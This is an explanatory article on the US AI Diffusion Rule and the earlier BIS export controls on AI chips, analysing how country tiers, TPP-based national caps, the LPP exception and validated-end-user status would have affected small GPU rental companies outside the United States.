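# How the AI Diffusion Rule would have governed small overseas GPU providers

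## GPU rental companies and US chip controls before 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US Commerce Department regulation that would have required a licence to send advanced artificial-intelligence chips to almost any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In May, before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of the text from the regulations, so no company ever had to comply. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers, capped the computing power that most of them could import, and given easier terms to data-centre operators with advance approval from Washington. It still matters to companies that rent out graphics processors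 (GPUs) abroad because terms like these determine whether they can grow.

Small overseas GPU providers have their headquarters outside the United States and run anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of chips. They buy servers built around Nvidia or AMD processors, usually eight to a machine, and install them in their own building or in space leased from a data-centre landlord. They sell access by the hour to customers who connect over the internet, while the chips stay in the data centre. Income rises with the number of chips, and hardly any country makes such chips itself, so providers have to import them to expand. Those imports also depend on American law, because the United States claims authority over most of these chips wherever they are made. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, import servers too, but they have data centres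 in many countries and can send the next shipment wherever the law makes that easiest, which a provider with a single site outside Kuala Lumpur or Warsaw cannot do.

### The vocabulary of export control

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, still apply to a server after it has left the United States and changed hands. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a distributor in Singapore sends servers to Jakarta. A transfer (in-country) is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as when a provider sells used servers to a local competitor. Any of the three can require a licence, which BIS grants on application for a particular transaction. For many goods, the regulations also specify whether officials review applications with a presumption of approval, with a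 presumption of denial, or case by case. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without applying, provided the shipment meets stated conditions.

The paperwork for a shipment names an ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the goods, not a freight forwarder or other intermediary. When a rental company buys servers, it is the ultimate consignee. The customers who rent those servers receive no goods and are not named in the paperwork.

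Nvidia and AMD design their processors in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced ones, and other firms assemble the servers in several countries. A server can therefore reach a buyer in Asia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule reaches very widely because chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software. But it has several versions for different kinds of goods, and each applies only to the destinations, uses or buyers that BIS has specified. Under a separate test, the EAR also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. If a foreign-made item outside the United States meets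 neither test, the EAR do not apply to it and the seller needs no licence.

### How the rules count chips

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the regulations, as reproduced in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's guide to the January 2025 rule, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

with the result added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Such an operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and manufacturers by convention count it as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. In practice, then, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed that the maker prints on the data sheet, and the calculation comes down to multiplying that speed by the number of bits in each number the chip handles.

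The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, has a published peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the same chip runs at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and multiplying by 8 gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision gains no TPP. The B200, from the next generation, reaches about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. Data sheets often give speeds twice as high, on the assumption that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the regulations use the lower figure.

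| Equipment | TPP with H100s | TPP with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |
| One server of eight chips | about 127,000 | about 288,000 |
| 100 servers (800 chips) | about 12.7 million | about 28.8 million |
| 10,000 chips | about 158 million | about 360 million |

A limit in TPP caps computing power rather than the number of chips. A provider that replaces its H100s one for one with B200s more than doubles its TPP.

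### October 2022 and October 2023

The controls on AI chips began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022. It covered processors that passed both a threshold for computing speed (4,800, in a forerunner of TPP) and one for the rate of data exchange with other chips. At first these chips needed a licence only for export to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. Rental companies outside China and Macau could keep buying the chips as before. The foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies generally could too, because the licence requirement depended on where the chips were delivered.

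A year later BIS rewrote the controls in a second rule with the same main title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective from 17 November 2023. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry and that they could not tell how to do the calculation, so BIS introduced TPP and defined its terms. It also dropped the data-exchange threshold. The strictest category now covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, a measure of performance per square millimetre of silicon, was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. A second, milder category covered some weaker processors. The January 2025 rule built on the strictest category.

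The new geographic scope mattered more to rental companies. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several. Group D:1 lists countries of national-security concern, D:4 countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 countries under an American arms embargo. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other trusted partners. From November 2023, the most strictly controlled chips needed a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so this requirement did not cover it.

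BIS reviewed licence applications for Macau and the embargoed countries of D:5 under a presumption of denial. Mayer Brown's list of D:5 countries for January 2025 has two dozen names, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia. For the other countries where a licence was required, BIS applied a presumption of approval, because the concern there was that chips would be diverted to China. The presumption changed to denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

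That headquarters test applied well beyond the countries on the licence list. BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China, and it wanted to stop them from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train AI models there. The 2023 rule therefore required a licence even in places that otherwise needed none, such as Germany or Singapore, whenever the seller knew that the chips were going to a company that had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A distributor selling a server with these chips to a Singapore rental company whose parent was in Shenzhen had to apply for a licence and could expect a refusal, but it could sell the same server without a licence to a Singapore rental company that had no such parent.

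BIS gave the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing the same scope, so it now applied to foreign-made chips and servers bound for the licence countries, and to those bound anywhere in the world for companies that met the headquarters test. BIS also required US exporters to print the control classification of these chips and servers on the commercial invoice, to help foreign buyers and resellers identify controlled items. A small provider that buys through two or three middlemen may otherwise have no easy way to learn the classification.

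### Malaysia, India, Poland and the Gulf

The 2022 and 2023 rules changed little for a provider in Malaysia, because Malaysia was in none of the three D groups. India and Poland were both in A:5. In all three countries, a locally owned rental company could import H100s without a licence or a limit on quantity. It still had to obey the prohibitions that apply everywhere, such as those on military and weapons uses and on dealings with companies on BIS's Entity List (foreign firms to which exports need special permission). Its suppliers were supposed to investigate warning signs. A rental company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence to import the same chips.

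From November 2023, by contrast, every H100 bound for a data centre in Riyadh or Dubai needed a licence, because Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are all in group D:4 and in neither of the A groups that would have exempted them. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a May 2025 article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin in the National Law Review, attributes the restrictions on Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to the risk of diversion. The official policy was to presume approval, but the exporter or reexporter normally files the application, so a small Gulf company had to find a supplier willing to apply for a modest order, then wait without knowing when its machines would arrive. Exports to Vietnam and Kazakhstan also needed licences, so small providers there faced the same difficulty.

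A licence also imposed obligations after delivery. In its replies to public comments on the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security interpreted "in-country transfer" broadly. Sending a machine to a repair shop in the same city counts as a transfer, because repair is a new use, and so does handing it to another company for storage. A technician's visit to the owner's site does not count, as long as the owner keeps possession and control. Each transfer of licensed goods needs its own authorisation unless the original licence already allows it or an exception applies. An operator in Dubai therefore had to check its licence before sending a faulty server out for repair, whereas an operator in Warsaw, whose chips had arrived without any licence requirement, could generally send one out without checking.

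The 2023 rule left the Gulf provider one easier way to buy, a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It covered the milder category of data-centre chips and powerful processors that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which in practice meant top-end gaming cards. For sales to China and the rest of D:5, the exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection. For other licence countries, the exporter needed only a written purchase order, without notifying BIS, provided there was no military user or use. The exception was useful to the rental companies that build their business on gaming cards, as some do. It did not cover the H100, and customers training large models want H100s or better.

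### The data-centre programme of October 2024

On 2 October 2024 BIS offered data-centre operators in the licence countries an alternative to seeking approval for each shipment. It extended the validated end user (VEU) programme, under which BIS examines a foreign company once and then lets suppliers ship to it without individual licences. The programme had previously served factories and laboratories in China and India, such as the memory-chip plants of Samsung and SK hynix. The new rule (Federal Register 2024, 89 FR 80080) opened it to data centres in any destination where advanced chips needed a licence, except the D:5 countries. Operators in the Gulf, Vietnam and Kazakhstan could therefore apply. The programme didn't cover operators in Malaysia, India and Poland, who had no need of it because their suppliers could already ship without a licence.

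The rule set no minimum size. An operator could apply itself, or an exporter could apply on its behalf, and approval covered almost any controlled equipment that the data centre needed. What the application had to contain was another matter:

- the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its dealings with governments, armed forces and firms on US restricted-party lists;
- a list of current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or similar exceptional circumstance prevented it;
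- the physical and electronic security of each site, and the rules for staff access;
- an information-security plan, including logging, the vetting of personnel, the response to incidents, and an account of how much computing power each kind of use would take;
- the layout of the network and the names of its service providers;
- a plan to keep equipment of Chinese origin out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of the supply chain.

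The last item alone could force a small provider to rebuild if it already had Chinese network switches in its racks. The company also had to accept on-site inspections by US officials. Twice a year it had to report its inventory, when equipment arrived, how it was using its computing power, and who its customers were and how much they used.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would review applications thoroughly. The reviewing committee would consider whether the host country had given the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. This was outside the applicant's control, because its national government had to take the matter up with the Commerce and State Departments. A company with 500 GPUs would find it harder to get its government to open such talks than a state-backed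 operator in Abu Dhabi would, and it would have to write much the same security plans as a company with 50,000. BIS seems to have expected few applicants, since its paperwork estimate allowed for ten applications.

Approval was also limited to named sites in one country, and the operator could move equipment only between its own approved sites there. It needed separate permission to send a server to another country. A company that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licences.

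BIS could attach conditions to an approval. According to examples in the Federal Register, an operator might have to deny access to anyone working for a company or country of concern and promise not to supply such customers with computing power above a set threshold. No general export control rule then imposed such conditions on companies that rent out computers.

### Renting is not exporting

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. The regulations govern the shipping or transmission of goods, software and technology, and the provider sends the user none of these. The provider also does not become the exporter of whatever the customer produces with the machines and then sends abroad.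 Because the service is outside the regulations, the provider has no duty under them to ask about a customer's nationality.

Under the limits BIS attached, sending a customer software, manuals or technical help that is not publicly available can be an export. American companies and individuals also may not provide a service if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that it will directly assist missile work in a D:4 country or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This restriction would affect a Malaysian rental company mainly through any American staff. BIS did not rule on economic sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs.

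In 2009, some computers were exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS also held that such conditions still applied when the computers were rented out, although the rental service itself was unregulated. It exempted clouds that spread each job over a shifting pool of machines, where nobody could tell which user was on which computer. Many GPU providers, however, rent a fixed block of servers to one tenant for months. By BIS's reasoning, they could hardly claim not to know which machines the tenant was using, so a condition on access in an export licence would bind them.

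The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed its position in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned software that customers run on a distant server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that the software is not exported, because the user sends in data and gets processed data back, though some technology might cross the border in the process. DeButts (2014), in a lawyer's note on the opinion, counted it as the third in a series, after opinions in 2009 and January 2011, and thought it completed the guidance on how cloud companies could lawfully serve customers abroad. None of the three was a regulation. The 2009 letter rested expressly on the facts the company had presented, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

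The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left this position unchanged when it began to control AI chips in 2022. One commenter on the 2022 rule noted that Chinese users could move their work to rented machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked BIS to explain how the new controls fitted with its old opinions. BIS answered in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response. It asked cloud companies for comments, including on whether they should have to verify their customers' identities. Sheppard Mullin, in the National Law Review, read the exchange as an admission that the chip rules did not cover rented computing. This is the natural reading, since BIS would not have needed to look for a way to regulate rented computing if it thought it already had the power to do so.

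The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the same gap as lasting until BIS acted on remote access in November 2026. In late 2024, therefore, a Malaysian-owned provider could import a thousand H100s without a licence and rent them all to a company in Beijing, as long as it did not violate sanctions or the weapons prohibitions. If the Beijing company had set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy the same chips, the supplier would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

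## The January 2025 rule: country tiers, a worldwide licence and national caps

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for that Malaysian provider's next order of H100s, with an exception for small yearly quantities. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) contrasted the old "simple line drawn around China" and a few other countries with the new system, which governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could have, where they could install them and how they had to secure them.

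### The purpose of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded from the way companies build AI models that it could influence the spread of the most capable AI by controlling large clusters of chips and the model weights trained on them. Weights are the numerical values that determine how a model responds to an input. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months, and in early 2025 the leading developers were increasing that scale several-fold each year. Once a model is trained, anyone who steals its weights can copy them and immediately send them anywhere.

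BIS based the 2022 and 2023 rules on the fear that military and intelligence services in China and other countries of concern could use even small numbers of chips, so it controlled small shipments to a limited set of places. In January 2025 it kept those controls and added limits on large quantities going everywhere else. It wanted companies to build the biggest training clusters in countries with comparatively little risk of diversion or misuse, and to store the weights of the best American models abroad only under strict security. It also wanted to know where the chips were. Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and a worldwide licence requirement would leave no such countries.

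BIS did not want to cut off ordinary buyers. It wrote that foreign companies could not get the full benefit of AI without large numbers of chips, and that they might find uses American companies would miss. The White House stated the commercial aim more bluntly in its fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying that the world's AI should run "on American rails". It added that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were for no more than about 1,700 advanced GPUs and would need no licence. It gave no figures to support this, but BIS seems to have shared the expectation, since it estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 filings.

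### A licence for every destination

From the compliance date, a supplier would have needed a licence to send any chip in the strictest category, or any server containing one, to any country, though the rule relaxed this requirement for particular buyers. BIS kept its 2023 technical thresholds, so the requirement covered the H100 and everything faster.

BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match the worldwide licence requirement, replacing the rule's list of country groups with the word "worldwide". A server that a Taiwanese company assembled in Mexico and shipped to Warsaw would have come under American law even if it contained too little American content to be covered on that basis alone.

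The requirement also applied to transfers within a country. A provider in Kuala Lumpur that wanted to sell its old H100s to a competitor in the same city would have needed authorisation.

Several exceptions and approvals then removed the need for a licence:

- Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), for companies based in Tier 1 countries;
- Low Processing Performance (LPP), for small yearly quantities;
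- Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), for private companies outside Tier 3 that develop, produce or store the chips;
- Advanced Computing Authorized, an existing exception for powerful processors that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which BIS extended to every country outside Tier 3;
- trusted status for data-centre operators, as a national or universal validated end user (NVEU or UVEU).

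A Malaysian or Polish company that rented out gaming cards would have noticed little change, because the extended exception covered non-data-centre processors. The ACM exception was less directly useful to rental companies. A distributor could have used it to keep servers in a Singapore warehouse, but a provider could not have used it to fill its own racks, because it allowed only development, production and storage, and excluded training. If no exception or approval applied, the supplier would have had to apply for a licence, and the likely decision depended on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

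### Three groups of countries

BIS defined the country groups by lists in the regulations. The word "tier" came from lawyers and commentators, as in the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

| Group | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and Canada; in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; in Europe, the United Kingdom, Norway, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland | No licence under AIA, if the buyer passed a headquarters test and signed a certification |
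| Tier 2 | All countries in neither of the other groups | Licence, with approval presumed up to a national cap, unless an exception or trusted status applied |
| Tier 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5, which included Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe | Licence, with denial presumed |

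BIS chose the Tier 1 countries because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because their industries would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. BIS did not publish an assessment of each country or explain why others did not qualify.

Tier 2 included many close US partners, among them Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and the NATO members Poland and Portugal. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, so a GPU rental company could face different terms in Poland than in Germany. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a regulatory database, put the number of capped countries at about 120.

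Tier 2 combined countries that the 2023 rule had treated differently. Providers in Malaysia, India and Poland could previously import H100s without a licence, but would now have needed an exception, trusted status or a licence for each order. Providers in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan already needed licences, with approval presumed, but had faced no published limit on quantity. Membership of group A:5 or A:6, which had exempted Israel from a licence requirement in 2023, no longer made a difference for the most strictly controlled chips.

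BIS changed almost nothing for Tier 3. It continued to presume denial of licences for shipments to those countries, and for shipments anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in May 2026 guidance that, for the most strictly controlled chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the worldwide requirement for Chinese and other Tier 3 companies into a different part of the regulations, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement.

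### The Tier 1 exception and its headquarters test

Under AIA, a supplier could ship chips to a company in a Tier 1 country without a licence only if the company and any ultimate parent were also headquartered in Tier 1. The rule was therefore stricter than the White House fact sheet, which stated that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to 18 allies and partners.

To use AIA, a company had to come from one of 19 named places. A Polish rental company with a data centre in Frankfurt would therefore have failed the test, although its chips were going to Germany. A Berlin company would also have failed if an owner in Abu Dhabi had taken it over. The 2023 headquarters test would not have applied to either company, because it covered only companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries.

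A company that failed still had a good chance of a licence for a site in Tier 1. BIS wrote that it would presume approval for buyers either headquartered or located in Tier 1. But it also applied the rules on national caps to companies headquartered elsewhere, without exempting their Tier 1 sites. The Polish company could reasonably have argued that Germany had no cap and that the presumption of approval should apply. It would still have had to find a supplier willing to apply for a licence and then wait for a decision, while a German competitor could have ordered machines without doing either.

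The German company had some paperwork of its own. The ultimate consignee, which BIS defined here as the owner of the chips, had to sign a certification once for each supplier. It promised not to do any of the following without permission from BIS:

- send or transfer the chips to uses or users that the regulations prohibit;
- transfer them to any company with its location, headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1;
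- rent them out for the training of a controlled AI model to any such company.

The supplier had to tell the buyer how the regulations classified the equipment and give written notice with each shipment that it was using AIA. It had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, so for most small providers in Tier 1 the certification would have stayed in the supplier's files.

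Another condition on AIA had little to do with rental companies. According to Perkins Coie, BIS issued a supplementary rule on 16 January 2025 under which certain chips qualified for the exception only if they came from approved or authorised designers. BIS wanted to stop unreliable designers from misreporting what they were asking chip factories to make.

### Model weights and rented computing

The promise about renting was new for cloud companies. Since 2009 BIS had maintained that renting out computing power was not an export. It did not withdraw that opinion in January 2025, but it made a promise about rental customers one of the conditions for getting chips without a licence. It also controlled the weights of certain AI models, which customers can produce on rented machines.

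The rule controlled the weights of "closed" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. According to Perkins Coie, this was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models in early 2025. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies based in Tier 1, and BIS intended to refuse most applications for recipients based elsewhere. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. A new foreign direct product rule brought weights under American law if a developer had produced them abroad on controlled chips.

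BIS added a warning for computing providers to its compliance guidance. If a provider helped train a controlled model for a customer based outside Tier 1, the customer might send the weights abroad without a licence, and the provider might have aided the violation. The provider was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. In the preamble, BIS addressed this advice to American cloud companies, but the warning's wording was not limited to them.

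A small fleet could hardly have reached the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is fairly typical for training, complete about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and would need about eight years to reach it. Ten thousand would need about ten months, so the rule would have mattered to larger providers if one customer rented the whole fleet. BIS placed no new restrictions on access to finished models through an online interface, and it allowed even its trusted operators to rent out machines for running models.

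### The country cap

BIS limited each Tier 2 country to 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 as a whole. The limit applied to the installed base, so it did not renew each year. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, so a Malaysian provider that had stocked up in 2024 would have kept its fleet without using any of the national allowance.

Suppose a provider in Warsaw wanted 200 servers with eight B200s each. The 1,600 chips have a combined TPP of 57.6 million, about 7 per cent of Poland's cap. The provider would first have signed a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on the licence. Its supplier would then have applied for a licence covering only Poland, attaching the contract and stating the total TPP. If enough of the cap remained, BIS would have presumed approval, generally limiting the licence to the quantity ordered. The supplier would normally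 have had one year to ship, whereas most export licences last four years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted licences rather than deliveries, so it would have deducted the 57.6 million from the allowance before the servers reached Warsaw. It planned to report each country's total on a public dashboard on the web page that carries its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Every application needed a purchase order, so a company could not easily have reserved part of the cap before it had a deal.

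Other companies could have used up Poland's cap, however. The rule set nothing aside for small buyers and did not limit how much of the cap a single buyer could take, so an early order for 20,000 B200s would have consumed 91 per cent of it. According to the BIS web page, any TPP licensed to a company without trusted status counted against the host country's cap, with no exception for Tier 1 companies, so an American cloud company without trusted status could have used part of Poland's cap for its own data centre there.

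A company headquartered in a Tier 1 country might also have kept importing chips into Poland after the cap was full. BIS wrote that it would presume approval for such applicants, wherever the chips were going. Two law firms, ArentFox Schiff in *The Parting Blow* and Perkins Coie, read the policy that way. But the regulation also applied the cap to all shipments "to or within" a Tier 2 country, so both provisions covered a Tier 1 company in Warsaw. If the lawyers were right, that company could have drawn on Poland's allowance without being subject to its limit, while a Polish company would have been bound by it.

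Shipments under LPP, shipments to NVEUs and UVEUs, and shipments under ACM for manufacturing or storage did not count toward the national caps. Gaming cards shipped under Advanced Computing Authorized needed no licence, so BIS would have had no licensed quantity to add to the total.

Chips also stopped counting if they broke or if their owner lost, sold or moved them elsewhere. This would have helped a provider that replaced old machines. However, BIS planned to calculate each country's total from the licences it had granted, and although it required trusted operators to report such losses, it set out no comparable procedure for ordinary licence holders. It also described the calculation inconsistently. The preamble referred to the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", whereas the regulation, which carries the legal force, used a cumulative total from 2025.

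Once a country reached its cap, BIS would have reviewed further applications under a "policy of denial". ArentFox Schiff calls this a presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to rebut, but the regulation's term is stricter. Perkins Coie took the policy to mean that BIS would simply refuse. A provider in that country would then have had to rely on an exception or trusted status, or wait for space under the cap.

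### Doubling the cap

A government could obtain up to twice the normal allowance, or 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the United States that it would protect advanced chips. The White House described arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with American efforts. The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks, and BIS would then add the country to a list in the regulations. The list was empty when BIS published the rule.

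An individual company could not give these assurances. If a supplier wanted to exceed the normal cap, it was supposed to say so in its licence application and name foreign government officials whom the US government could contact. A provider could therefore prompt its government to negotiate, but its expansion would still depend on the outcome of the talks.

Every Tier 2 country without an agreement had the same allowance, whatever its population or the size of its industry. ArentFox Schiff noted this uniformity. In H100s, the cap came to one chip for roughly every 28,000 of India's 1.4 billion people and one for about every 13 people in Luxembourg. A provider in Luxembourg might never have come near the limit, while one in India would have shared the same number of chips with the rest of the country's data-centre industry.

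A national cap was also an indirect way to prevent large training clusters. Twenty-five providers that each imported 2,000 H100s under licence would have filled a country's cap, although none of them could have trained a frontier model in a reasonable time. One buyer with all 50,000 chips in a single cluster could have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. BIS relied on the frontier advancing, and expected the cap to allow the development of any model short of it.

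### Fewer chips as chips get faster

The White House gave the cap as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs. To convert it for a particular chip, one divides the cap by the chip's TPP:

number of chips = 790,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

The national cap works out to 50,000 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800. Because the result is so even, BIS probably started from a round number of H100s and converted it into TPP. The number is lower for later chips. For comparison, a rule on sales to China a year later set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP, which was high enough to include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

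| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the normal cap | Chips within the doubled cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Chip at the 21,000 ceiling | 21,000 | about 37,600 | about 75,200 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 21,900 | about 43,900 |
| Hypothetical chip twice as fast as a B200 | 72,000 | about 11,000 | about 21,900 |

A country that bought only B200s could have bought fewer chips under the doubled cap than a country that bought only H100s could have under the normal cap. The White House was careful to express the doubled figure in "today's advanced GPUs".

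The cap allowed the same nominal computing power in every row, so it did not penalise efficient chips as such. It was a problem for rental companies because demand grows with each generation of chips, and customers training large models want the newest. The cap stayed flat through 2027, while the separate allowances for NVEUs rose.

Replacing machines would also have used some of the country's allowance. If a provider replaced 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B200s, the new chips would have added 36 million TPP to the country's total. If the provider had imported the H100s under licence since 2025, removing them would have subtracted 15.8 million, for a net increase of about 20 million. H100s imported before 2025 had never counted towards the total, so removing them would have subtracted nothing.

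BIS set no figures for the years after 2027. It planned to review the allowances each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and without a change the licensing policy would have stayed in place. A company signing a five-year lease for data-centre space in 2025 could not have known how many chips it would be allowed to install in the last two years of the lease.

### The calendar

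The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it was published in the Federal Register. Companies had until 15 May to comply and to submit comments. The official record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 comments. Shipments already under way on 15 May could have been completed under the old terms by 16 June.

Some provisions applied sooner. BIS made the new exceptions and authorisations available immediately for companies that could act quickly, and it began counting licences against the national caps on 13 January. For four months, this would have affected countries unevenly. A supplier to Riyadh already needed a licence, which counted against Saudi Arabia's cap, while a supplier to Kuala Lumpur could still ship without one. BIS had announced that it would count exports from January, but it planned to calculate the totals from licences, so shipments to Malaysia that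 needed no licence might not have been counted.

BIS delayed the most demanding security conditions until 15 January 2026. These covered chip and data protection, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting, and they applied to trusted data-centre operators and to certain sites abroad that stored controlled model weights. Neither deadline took practical effect, because BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to a later update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

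## The routes open to a small provider

A rental company based in Malaysia, Poland or any other Tier 2 country would have had three ways to buy H100s or faster chips. It could have bought a limited number each year under the Low Processing Performance (LPP) licence exception, relied on a supplier to obtain a licence, or applied to the US Bureau of Industry and Security for trusted status as a National Validated End User (NVEU). LPP would have suited a company adding a few hundred chips at a time. A company that outgrew it would have needed one of the other two routes, which were harder.

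### Small orders under LPP

LPP allowed suppliers to ship up to 26.9 million TPP to one ultimate consignee in each calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s (212 eight-GPU servers) or about 750 B200s (93 servers). Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the same allowance would have covered fewer than 500 of Nvidia's GB300s, which were due in late 2025.

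The allowance renewed every January, so a provider in Warsaw could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. From 2025 through 2027 it could have imported 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s, without using any of Poland's cap. The regulation, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), limited each year's total but not the number of shipments or suppliers.

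The paperwork was light. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the supplier had to get a signed certification from the buyer before shipping. In it the buyer:

- confirmed that it knew which equipment was coming under LPP;
- promised not to pass the equipment on to uses or users that the regulations prohibit;
- declared that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under LPP that year.

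The supplier then had 30 days after the shipment to email a copy to BIS. It also had to email BIS before sending any shipment of 3.2 million TPP. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's guide, reads that figure as a minimum. An order of 26 H100 servers or 12 B200 servers would have exceeded it. The advance email was only a notice, so the supplier did not have to wait for an answer. The buyer itself had to tell BIS when it had received its full allowance for the year.

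The rule is less clear about how LPP would have combined with licensed purchases. The annual limit applied to shipments under LPP, so a provider could presumably have taken 1,700 H100s that way and applied for a licence for the rest. But the rule's definition of "cumulative TPP" covered all the advanced chips a buyer received in the year, so a provider that had already imported 2,000 H100s under a licence would have had no LPP allowance left until January. The certification supports the first reading, because it mentions only chips received under LPP.

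LPP would have helped small providers in the Gulf, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which had needed a licence for even one H100 since November 2023. Patel and colleagues noted the irony that a rule meant to tighten controls loosened them for Middle Eastern and Central Asian buyers. However, the rule had a drafting flaw and, read literally, would have denied LPP to these same countries. Another provision in AGORA's copy of the rule lists the only licence exceptions that suppliers could use for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from those also in A:5 or A:6. The list includes AIA and ACM but omits LPP, although LPP's own terms excluded only Macau and D:5.

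The omission was probably a mistake. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a filing notice for exporters, states that the government's electronic filing system would accept LPP shipments to every country except Macau and those in D:5. A cautious supplier to Riyadh might still have asked BIS for confirmation before shipping.

### Affiliates and leasing companies
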